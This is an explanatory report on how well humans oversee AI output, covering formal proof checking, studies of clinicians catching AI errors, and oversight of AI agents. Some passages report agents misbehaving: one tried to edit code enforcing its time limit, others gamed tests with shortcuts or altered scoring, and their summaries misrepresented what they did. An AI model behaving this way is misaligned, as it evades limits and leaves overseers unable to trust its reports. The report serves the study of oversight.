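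On 25 November Douglas and colleagues reported that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. Anyone with a powerful enough computer could have used Lean to confirm the proof of the formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test, but it took specialists to see that this theorem was a little too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee formulated stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, a problem that proof checkers are not designed to detect.

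How much of this judgement is still needed depends on what experts have already agreed. Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude, on 20 November 2026, and Fukui reports that a public process certified it within a day. People had written the formal statement years earlier for Mathlib, Lean's main library, so nobody had to work out how to express the hypothesis. The classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem in algebra, was a harder case because its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. When the Xena post appeared, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

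If nobody reviews what a definition means, a problem with it can spread as mathematicians and AI systems reuse it. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, calls this buildup "semantic debt". The library keeps passing every check while its users lose track of which mathematical claims they can rely on.

The phrase "checked in Lean" can also mislead people about what the computer checked. OpenAI's October release included 290 papers with Lean code, and by the Xena post's count, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. Although these are mismatches between a claim and its source, a layperson would struggle to find them because reading either one requires mathematics. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found a different mismatch in OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid flow, where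 the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Lean checks only the formal proof, so its approval doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

### When a review pays for itself

Outside mathematics, most checking still costs someone's time, and an expert's time costs more. For a typical piece of AI output, review is worth paying for when

error rate × catch rate × loss avoided > cost of review + cost of false alarms

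The left side is the expected saving. The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong, and the loss avoided is what an undetected error would have cost, minus the cost of correcting it. On the right, the cost of false alarms is the share of outputs that are correct, times the false-alarm rate, times the cost of sorting out each false alarm.

The following numbers are illustrative. A hospital's AI system writes 100 reports, and 10 are wrong. An expert charges £50 to review a report, and a novice charges £10. Each false alarm wastes £20.

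| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports caught (of 10) | 8 | 3 |
| Correct reports flagged (of 90) | 9 | 18 |
| Cost of review | £5,000 | £1,000 |
| Cost of false alarms | £180 | £360 |
| Net gain if each catch saves £1,000 | £2,820 | £1,640 |
| Net gain if each catch saves £500 | −£1,180 | £140 |

For a single report at the higher stakes, the expert's expected saving is 0.10 × 0.80 × £1,000 = £80, against costs of £50 + £1.80 = £51.80. The novice's is 0.10 × 0.30 × £1,000 = £30, against £10 + £3.60 = £13.60. Both reviews are worth their cost, but the expert's has the larger expected net saving, at £28.20 compared with £16.40. If each catch saves only £500, the expert's review costs more than it is expected to save, while the novice's is still expected to save slightly more than it costs. With these figures, the expert is the better choice when a catch saves more than about £764.

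The calculation can mislead because it treats all errors as equally serious and combines all five kinds. A script that won't run may waste an hour, while a wrong method may lead the hospital to keep a useless checklist for years. If the serious errors are the ones only the expert can find, the table understates the expert's value.

A novice reviewer can also stop being useful as the system improves. Suppose the three errors the novice caught were all broken code or misreported sources, and a new version of the system no longer makes those mistakes. Seven wrong reports remain in every hundred, all with faults that take subject knowledge to find. The novice now catches none of them and costs the hospital £1,372 per hundred reports, including false alarms. The expert still catches five. If each catch saves £1,000, expert review saves £5,000 and costs £5,186, so it loses a little money, but it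 pays comfortably if each catch saves £2,000. The hospital has to know which kinds of error are left to see any of this, because the fall in the error rate from 10% to 7% doesn't show it.

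## How often experts and novices catch AI errors

The last example used invented catch rates of 80% for the expert and 30% for the novice. To measure real catch rates, researchers need to know which AI outputs are wrong, so they usually choose or create the errors themselves and then record who accepts them. Most of these experiments have tested doctors. More experienced people generally catch more errors, but they still accept many wrong answers.

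### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast-imaging findings. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, though the researchers had supplied it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

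| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were right, so testing them only on those cases would hide the effect of experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. But the very experienced group, who averaged over 15 years of experience, still gave the wrong rating more than half the time, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher.

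These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary practice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. Because the radiologists had a suggestion for every image, there are no unaided ratings for comparison, and it is unclear how many of their mistakes the suggestions caused. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. It reduced their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases.

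AI can also mislead people by failing to mark a cancer. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 71% without the prompts but only 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade news report on the study, adds that readers looked at these cases less often and for shorter periods. The readers could recognise most of these cancers without AI, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the drop. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually high share of AI errors.

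### When a wrong answer comes with evidence

One way to help overseers is to show them the sources behind an answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites passages from them. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answers.

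Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Accuracy improved at every level of experience, but an average like this says little about how people respond when the system is wrong. Chanda and colleagues therefore used two measures from earlier research, which count only the cases where the physician and the system started out on different sides:

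relative AI reliance = wrong answers changed to CORA's right answer ÷ cases where the physician was wrong and CORA right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the physician was right and CORA wrong

When the 46 physicians were wrong and CORA's advice would have corrected them, they accepted it in 64.3% of cases (110 of 171). When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 64.6% of cases (31 of 48). A physician who always followed CORA would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse.

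Self-reliance is higher than the catch rate would be because it leaves out cases where the physician and CORA were both wrong from the start. The published counts imply 44 of these, and none ended with the right answer. That brings the decisions where CORA was wrong to 92, and physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of them, or about a third. In the other 17 of the 61 failures, the physician chose the right answer at first and then changed it. Better knowledge of dermatology might have prevented many of the 44 failures, but in the 17 the physician needed a reason to keep the original answer.

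The cited passages seem to have determined the outcome in many of those 17 cases. When CORA was wrong and the physicians saw no support in its citations, they kept their right answers in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When they thought at least one passage supported the wrong answer, they kept them in only 8 of 23 (34.8%). Apparent support also raised their adoption of CORA's correct answers from 34.0% to 76.9%.

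Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can cover the right disease and drug without containing the fact that answers the question. This makes mismatches between a claim and its source harder to find than the misreported trial in the hospital manager's report. The physicians knew the subject and had the passages in front of them, with relevant sentences highlighted, yet they sometimes thought a passage supported a claim when it didn't.

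The drop from 92% to 34.8% is based on only 48 decisions. It is also a correlation, because the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those already persuaded by it may have read the passages more generously. The study had no version without citations. Some of the overall improvement might have come from the physicians thinking about the question again.

Explaining an AI's prediction doesn't reliably protect people from its errors either. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked hospital clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of the clinicians saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not. Standard predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline.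 Systematically biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not mitigate the harm.

### Planted errors and false alarms

None of these medical studies reports a false-alarm rate. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, measured both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate with planted errors, mistakes that researchers put into AI output to see whether people find them. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, pacing and use of examples. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience first scored 12 videos themselves. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores.

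The researchers had changed some of EduPanel's scores by at least two points. They told the raters that the assistant could be wrong, but didn't mention the planted errors. Raters disagreed with 44% of the changed scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, the largest error the scale allows.

Dong and colleagues left out errors that a person could spot only with knowledge from outside the video. The 44% therefore applies to errors that a careful viewer could have found, and is weak evidence about errors that take subject knowledge to spot. One video did contain such an error, which nobody had planted. The video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm. EduPanel spotted this, but all 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially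 correct. One rater commented that they didn't know enough to judge it.

The raters revised only 21% of their own scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues infer that people often notice a problem but don't act on it. But a rater whose own score was already right should not change it after seeing a wrong AI score. Reluctance to revise protects people from bad advice but also makes them ignore good advice. Even so, on scores the researchers had not altered, the raters' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw EduPanel's assessment.

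One researcher settled the reference scores after reading EduPanel's comments, which could have biased the scores in the system's favour. The error-detection results barely changed when Dong and colleagues used other reference scores, including several based only on the raters' original judgements.

### What a flag is worth

Even with a 10% false-alarm rate, false alarms can easily outnumber caught errors. Suppose an overseer with EduPanel's rates checks 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The overseer catches 22 of the 50 errors and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 correct outputs. Only 22 of the 117 flags, or about 19%, point to a real error.

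The result depends heavily on how many outputs are wrong. If 200 of the 1,000 were wrong, the same overseer would catch 88 and raise 80 false alarms, so slightly more than half the flags would be right. If only 10 were wrong, about 4% of the flags would be right. Overseers of a system that rarely fails will therefore find that nearly all their flags are wrong, and they could learn to stop flagging outputs. The share of wrong outputs may also rise later if the system degrades.

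Signal detection theory shows how the 44% and the 10% are related. In its simplest version, every output makes the overseer suspicious to some degree, and wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones. The levels of suspicion for wrong and correct outputs form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The overseer flags any output that arouses suspicion above a threshold, the criterion described earlier.

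Suspicion can be measured in standard deviations above the average for correct outputs. A false-alarm rate of 10% puts the threshold at 1.28, because a tenth of a bell curve lies above that point. Since 44% of wrong outputs exceed the same threshold, their average must lie slightly below it, at 1.13. The distance between the two averages is the overseer's sensitivity:

d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13

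Given this figure, the theory predicts that a random wrong output will seem more suspicious than a random correct one about 79% of the time. In the EduPanel study, planted errors received less agreement than correct scores 77% of the time, so the simple version of the theory fits these data fairly well.

The next table compares an overseer who has EduPanel's rates with two hypothetical overseers, one with the same sensitivity but a lower threshold and one with the same threshold but greater sensitivity.

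| Overseer | Threshold | d′ | Errors caught (of 50) | Correct outputs flagged (of 950) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EduPanel's rates | 1.28 | 1.13 | 22 | 95 | 19% |
| More suspicious | 0.52 | 1.13 | 36 | 285 | 11% |
| More discerning | 1.28 | 2.00 | 38 | 95 | 29% |

The more suspicious overseer catches 14 more errors than the first but raises 190 more false alarms. If each false alarm takes five minutes to resolve, the extra ones add almost 16 hours of work. The more discerning overseer catches slightly more errors with no extra false alarms.

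To put the mammogram results in roughly the same terms, we can count a correct rating after a wrong suggestion as a catch and an incorrect rating after a correct suggestion as a false alarm. The inexperienced radiologists then have a catch rate of 19.8% and a false-alarm rate of 20.3%, so their d′ is about zero. It is about 0.2 for the moderately experienced group and 0.8 for the very experienced one. These d′ values are probably too low, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong category counts as having missed the error. They still suggest that experience improved the radiologists' ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

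### What experience changes

Two smaller studies from 2026 also compare people at different stages of training. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents (doctors training as specialists) written descriptions of 15 fictional breast-imaging cases. Each came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and the residents recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or another scan. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it, and each resident saw only one of them. Half the residents were in the last two years of training and had completed a rotation in breast radiology.

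Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested 21 clinicians and trainees with software that underlines possible signs of autism in a child's medical notes and suggests a diagnosis. Each participant decided whether to refer four real children for an autism evaluation, two with the software's help and two without.

The table gives the share of correct decisions in these two studies and in the mammogram experiment.

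| Task | Less experienced, AI right | Less experienced, AI wrong | More experienced, AI right | More experienced, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating mammograms | 79.7% | 19.8% | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Choosing the next step from a breast-imaging report | 77.3% | 45.3% | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Referring children for autism evaluation | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 |

In all three studies, experienced people did better than less experienced people when the AI was wrong, but how much better varied. Wrong estimates hardly affected the advanced residents, whereas the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Differences between the tasks may explain this. The residents had a written report that named the features of a lump, while the radiologists had to find the features on a mammogram. The radiologists had also just seen ten correct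 suggestions in a row, and many of the wrong estimates shown to the residents were far out of line with the report. No study has tested which of these differences matters.

The early-stage residents seem to have had some doubts. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 4 when it was right and 3 when it was wrong. For the advanced residents, the median fell from 5 to 1. In cases that were cancer, the early-stage residents chose the right next step 92% of the time with a sensible estimate and 48% with a wrong one. Their doubts were evidently too weak, or their knowledge too limited, for them to go against the wrong estimate.

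Only ten decisions in the autism study involved a wrong suggestion, too few to support much on their own. Leroy and colleagues suggest that trained clinicians' scepticism may have made them reject some good advice too, but the gap between 9 and 11 correct decisions out of 16 could easily be chance. An accident in the study is more informative. The researchers forgot to remove a sentence from one child's notes that said the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not, and only two of the six participants who saw that suggestion made the right decision, compared with three of the six who read the same notes without the software.

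Among specialists, those with more experience also rely modestly less on AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system. The researchers measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely). Average reliance was 0.51, and it fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. A ten-second countdown raised reliance from 0.48 to 0.54, about as much as moving down one band.

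The AI reduced the experts' average error but led them to more wrong answers about whether a sample had at least 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a common DNA test. It changed an expert's answer from wrong to right in 29 of 560 assessments, and from right to wrong in 38. Those 38 cases are 7% of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so this figure can't be compared with the share of AI errors that people missed in other studies.

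*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports how people with no medical training rated answers to medical questions. For trustworthiness, they gave accurate AI answers an average of 4.26, inaccurate AI answers 4.06 and doctors' answers 3.85. They also rated the inaccurate AI answers about as complete and satisfactory as the doctors'. These ratings don't measure how often participants caught errors, but they offer little sign that participants could tell which answers to doubt.

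These results are good evidence that experienced people follow wrong advice less often, but they don't establish why, because the groups differed in age, seniority and confidence as well as knowledge. A resident, for example, may hesitate to contradict a system for the same reasons they hesitate to contradict a consultant. Experienced people also still follow wrong advice sometimes, and people can't rely on their own confidence to tell them when advice is wrong. In the autism study, participants were about as confident after wrong suggestions as after right ones, and in the pathology study, experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. General knowledge of AI may not make up for a lack of expertise either. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice also misled physicians with 20 hours of AI-literacy training.

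### Expertise stretched to a neighbouring field

In *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, 2026), Forest Mars claims that experts reliably do worse than novices on problems that look like those in their own field but have different causes. Mars argues that when an organisation can't find the right specialist, using one from a related field can be worse than using a novice.

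An electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, shows how this might happen. A downward wave in certain parts of the recording can be a sign of heart disease in adults but is usually normal in young children. Suppose an AI system correctly reports that a young child's recording with this wave is normal, and the overseer is a cardiologist who treats only adults. The cardiologist takes the wave for a warning sign and overrules the system. A novice who had never learned what the wave means in adults would not have that reason to object.

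According to Mars, the expert in such a case feels no uncertainty, because they recognise the pattern as quickly and easily as they do in familiar work. Thinking harder may not help if the expert reasons with the same mistaken model. Colleagues may also defer to the expert's reputation. Mars expects the problem to be worst when two fields share a vocabulary, when people must decide quickly, and when they learn about their mistakes late or never.

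Mars presents this as a theory and reports no new experiments. Some of the evidence it cites supports a weaker claim. For example, surgeons recommend operations more often than other doctors do for the same patients, which shows that training shapes judgement but not that a novice would judge better. In GPQA, people with advanced training in one science did poorly on questions from another, which supports the weaker claim that expertise often doesn't carry over. But the test included no laypeople, so it can't show whether that training helped or hurt. The EduPanel raters who accepted the mistake about meiosis aren't evidence for the stronger claim either, because they had teaching experience but apparently didn't know the biology, and at least one of them was aware of that gap.

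A direct test would be to give the same AI reports on children's hearts to children's cardiologists, adult cardiologists and newly qualified doctors. If Mars is right, the adult cardiologists should do worse than the new doctors on the misleading cases and be more confident in their answers. Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to assume that an expert from a neighbouring field may know too little to catch some errors, and may not realise which ones.

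## Directing and reviewing an AI agent's work

Most people in those experiments judged one finished answer at a time, such as a rating or a diagnosis. An agent's overseer has more to judge. Suppose the hospital manager from the earlier example hands the question about the discharge checklist to an agent with access to the hospital's records. The agent plans the analysis, chooses which records to use, writes and runs code, works around any problems and writes a report. Passi and Singh point out that users delegate discretion as well as labour, because the agent decides how to reach the goal. They use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the space between what the user requests and what the agent does.

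Some choices in that gap change what a result means without making it look wrong. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of dropping incomplete records, which changes the population that an analysis describes. The hospital's incomplete records might mostly belong to emergency patients, and the report would then reveal little about them. An agent can also change how a program scores answers while all the program's existing tests still pass. Or it can delete saved data while tidying up at the end of a session, in which case the hospital might get a correct report but lose its data.

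A person overseeing an agent has to judge its plan, the assumptions behind the plan, the intermediate steps and the side effects, as well as the result. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who approve an agent's steps have to assess each decision as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the plan and everything the agent has done so far. They write that in practice, agents ask for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve.

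Passi and Singh studied these problems in a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents can do ordinary research tasks using methods scientists would accept. They divide oversight into steering before the agent starts, monitoring while it works, and auditing after it finishes.

### Steering before the work starts

Steering an agent means limiting what it may do and guiding how it does the task. Setting limits mostly requires knowing the system and what would be damaging to lose. A limit also has to work even if the agent tries to get around it. When researchers at Sakana AI tested an agent that runs scientific experiments, it responded to a time limit by trying to edit the code that set the limit.

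Guiding an agent takes more subject knowledge, and the biologists debated how much of their method to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the form of the output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. An agent with too little guidance may choose a poor method, but if the prompt gives too much, the scientist has already done most of the thinking and success is weak evidence of what the agent can do. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt but cost more to run with the maximal one.

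For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who regularly used agents, 12 of them at one company. Many drafted plans with the agent and split large tasks into pieces they could test separately. One described asking an agent for a journey from X to Y with a break at T. The agent might just add T to the list of places, whereas a programmer would see that the code needs a new setting for the length of the stop. The developers also relied on knowing the agent, since those who had learned which tasks it nearly always got right could save their detailed instructions for the rest.

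The *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar division of labour among teams in a data science competition. Several of the best teams diagnosed a model's problems themselves and then had the AI implement the fix. They also added variables based on clinical protocols, which nobody could have inferred from the data alone. Multiple teams said that accepting AI-built analyses uncritically had made their results worse. These are the teams' own explanations, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with teams that lacked the subject knowledge would be.

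### Monitoring while the agent works

Monitoring an agent means watching for signs of trouble so that a person can step in early. The biology laboratory had no live dashboard, but its lead researcher showed Passi and Singh how a simple plot could serve as a check. The agent had to label whether a fruit fly's leg was planted or swinging at each moment. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the line tracing one leg's position should rise as the other's falls. If it doesn't, something has already gone wrong, and there is no point in letting the agent continue. Using this check requires knowing how flies walk, although anyone can see whether two lines alternate.

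The same plot would not reveal another error. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another language, numbers it 1, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks plausible. Knowing about flies would not help much, because the overseer needs to know that the two languages number list items differently and that the agent used both.

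The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 rarely monitored their agents. Most never read an agent's reasoning while it worked, and some noticed trouble only through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers gave their agents small tasks, which were quick to finish and easy to check afterwards. Leaving an agent unmonitored is riskier on longer tasks, where an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

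People also change how they monitor a tool as they get used to it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users of the coding agent approve fewer individual steps but interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers the same Anthropic study, describes the increase in interruptions as small. Both articles are about experience with the tool, so neither shows what subject knowledge adds.

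### Auditing the finished work

After an agent finishes, an audit reconstructs what it did. In another of the laboratory's tasks, the agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed the test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. A different fly could have given a badly wrong answer, and someone who didn't know why biologists measure each animal separately might have seen nothing wrong with using one.

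The steps can also look reasonable when the answer is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that browses the web and lists its actions. In the first, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In later work, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new display that the agent was right. Checking ticket prices takes no specialist training, so the long record of steps was enough to make oversight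 difficult even when the subject was easy.

Such records can be long. In an example from Passi and Singh, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Most people would rather read the agent's own summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The summaries mentioned about one action in eleven, and a language model that saw only the summary could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

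Few users want a list of every file the agent opened, so a report can reasonably leave some things out. But the reports were no more complete in sessions where the user later had to correct the work. Reports also resembled the original plan more closely as the work departed further from it. An auditor who reads only the report could therefore believe that the agent had followed the plan.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers took similar shortcuts. Some treated a good plan as evidence of good work, some treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, and others trusted the agent when they didn't know enough to judge it. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it "looked legit". Another said they usually had to trust the agent about libraries they had never used.

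### Twenty professionals and a missing label

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave people with different amounts of data-science expertise the same agent and the same task. The participants were 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, software engineering, product management and design. Each thought aloud while working for 30 minutes with GitHub Copilot's agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task came from a hiring test that applicants had several days to complete without AI.

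The researchers sorted participants into experts and novices by how they rated their own experience and confidence in data science, not by job title. The eight experts were the five data scientists, two product managers and an engineer. The other 12 were novices.

Participants had to build a prototype model to predict which employees would leave a company. The data covered working habits, such as hours spent in meetings, but had no record of who had left. The instructions pointed this out and told participants to construct or simulate this missing label. When the researchers gave an agent the instructions alone, it built the label from some of the variables in the data and then used the same variables to predict the label.

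To see why this is a problem, suppose the agent labels people as having left if they work more than 10 hours a week outside normal hours and spend fewer than 5 hours with colleagues.

| Employee | Hours outside normal time | Hours with colleagues | Agent's label | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 3 | Left | Stayed |
| B | 12 | 4 | Left | Left |
| C | 13 | 15 | Stayed | Left |
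| D | 2 | 4 | Stayed | Stayed |

A model that uses the two columns of hours can learn the agent's rule and match its label for all four employees. The model looks perfect but is right about only two of them, and nobody can see this because the real data lacks the last column. Testing it on other employees wouldn't expose the problem, because the same rule would have produced their labels. In the researchers' trials, circular models like this had reported accuracies of about 90% or more. To catch the error, a person has to ask where the label came from or distrust such a high score.

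A sounder model might use data from earlier weeks to predict a label from a later week. Even then, the company would need records of actual departures to find out whether the model worked.

Participants submitted a notebook, a document that combines code, results and explanation. Ma and colleagues graded its completeness and validity, meaning how soundly participants dealt with the missing label and the circularity and tested the model. They also assessed whether participants could explain what they had built, including the label, the input variables and any circularity.

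| | Experts (8) | Novices (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Analyses that ran fully and showed example results | 2 | 6 |
| People who noticed the circularity | 2 | 0 |

The understanding averages leave out two people who barely started, and the validity averages leave out three whose notebooks had almost nothing to grade.

The experts' scores for understanding varied widely. Some were the highest in the study, but three of the eight experts scored zero after handing most of the work to the agent. One of those three passed the task to three more agents and ran out of time before reviewing their work. No novice scored above 60%. With so few people and such a wide spread, the gap between 51% and 22% could be due to chance. A t-test on the published averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05.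 The nine-point difference in validity is even weaker evidence.

Expertise also gave limited protection against circular models. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 built a circular one without noticing, including four experts. The two people who recognised the problem were both data scientists. Eight of the 20 participants couldn't say whether the data recorded who had left, even though the answer was in the instructions.

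The participants also reviewed, without AI help, a different analysis about who used an AI product at work. The researchers had planted eight errors in it. Fourteen people noticed that the analysis had excluded everyone who didn't use the product. Nobody noticed that the code didn't do what the text beside it claimed, or that the write-up never mentioned that its correlations were almost exactly zero. Careful reading can often reveal mismatches like these between a claim and its evidence.

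### Finishing the work or understanding it

Participants in the study who understood their work better tended to complete less of it. The seven with high understanding completed 30.4% of the notebook on average, while the 11 with low understanding completed 76.1%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.015). For example, two designers completed everything but scored zero on understanding, while a data scientist who understood everything completed 12.5%.

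People who made more decisions themselves tended to understand more but finish less. Experts more often explored the data first, broke the task into parts and questioned the agent's method, while novices more often pasted in the instructions and accepted the agent's output. Novices also tended to overestimate their own involvement. Seven of the 12 left more to the agent than they had said they would.

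Participants with high understanding didn't reliably produce better notebooks. Validity averaged 62% in their group and 51% in the other, but the difference was not significant. The time limit also makes the trade-off hard to interpret. With another day, the data scientist might well have finished, while the two designers might still have been unable to explain their models. Ma and colleagues didn't test this, but they suggest having participants continue the task afterwards and defend their work in a discussion.

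Effort alone didn't give novices the knowledge they lacked. One designer spent the session asking the agent about concepts, built almost nothing, and could later say only that the data had no record of departures. Another read the agent's output but admitted they couldn't spot problems in it. Two novices had agents check the work and ended up with complete notebooks, but neither caught the circularity.

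People who trusted AI more before the task felt more confident in their output afterwards (a correlation of 0.68) and were more engaged and satisfied, but their notebooks were not significantly more complete or valid. Trust also rose with expertise, so some of their confidence may have come from experience. Either way, an employer couldn't have used participants' confidence to judge the quality of their work.

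Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. They studied one company, one task and one agent, and participants rated their own expertise. Of their results, the trade-off between finishing and understanding depends least on those ratings, because it compares what participants could explain with what they produced.

### When experts redo the work

Experts can also make the opposite mistake and do the whole task themselves. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports this behavior in workshops with 12 people who had grading experience in computer science or psychology. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

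Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. All four groups later judged this inefficient. One participant knew their job was to oversee the AI but said the layout of the answers had drawn them back into old grading habits. Participants also had little information about where the AI was likely to go wrong, which made it harder to decide what they could skip.

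They then came up with ways to be more selective. Some would look first at unusual answers or at those with full marks or none, where they expected the AI to do worse. Others would look for students who might have failed because of a grading error. Choosing well takes enough subject knowledge to recognise an unusual answer, and knowledge of the AI's record. When the groups designed their own software, two left out the button for accepting or rejecting each grade because it encouraged people to regrade everything. One group also separated finding errors from fixing them.

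The workshops didn't measure how many grading errors anyone caught, so they can't show that selective checking works better. Regrading lets the expert form an independent opinion, but it uses up much of the time the AI was meant to save. Someone overseeing an agent could redo just one step. In the fly experiment, a biologist who calculated the averages for two or three flies and compared them with the agent's figures would probably have found the shortcut.

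## Noticing that a system is failing and taking over from it

The overseers described so far mostly judged one piece of work at a time, but sometimes the whole system gets worse. Suppose a hospital replaces its CT scanner, and the new images differ slightly from the ones its bleed-detection tool was trained on. The tool starts to miss bleeds that it would have found a month earlier. To protect patients, a radiologist has to notice the change, decide to stop relying on the tool, and read the scans without it. Takeover is the moment when a person stops relying on a system and does the task unaided.

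Noticing that a system is failing and taking over from it are separate steps, and a person can fail at either. A radiologist who reads scans well without help may never realise that an AI tool has changed, or may notice and still defer to it because it was right for so long.

### How an overseer could tell

If nobody tells the overseer which outputs were wrong, the main sign of trouble is disagreement. An overseer who forms an independent opinion of every case can notice that the system contradicts them more often than it used to. For a task with two possible answers, such as "bleed" or "no bleed", the expected rate is

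share of disagreements = h × (1 − a) + (1 − h) × a

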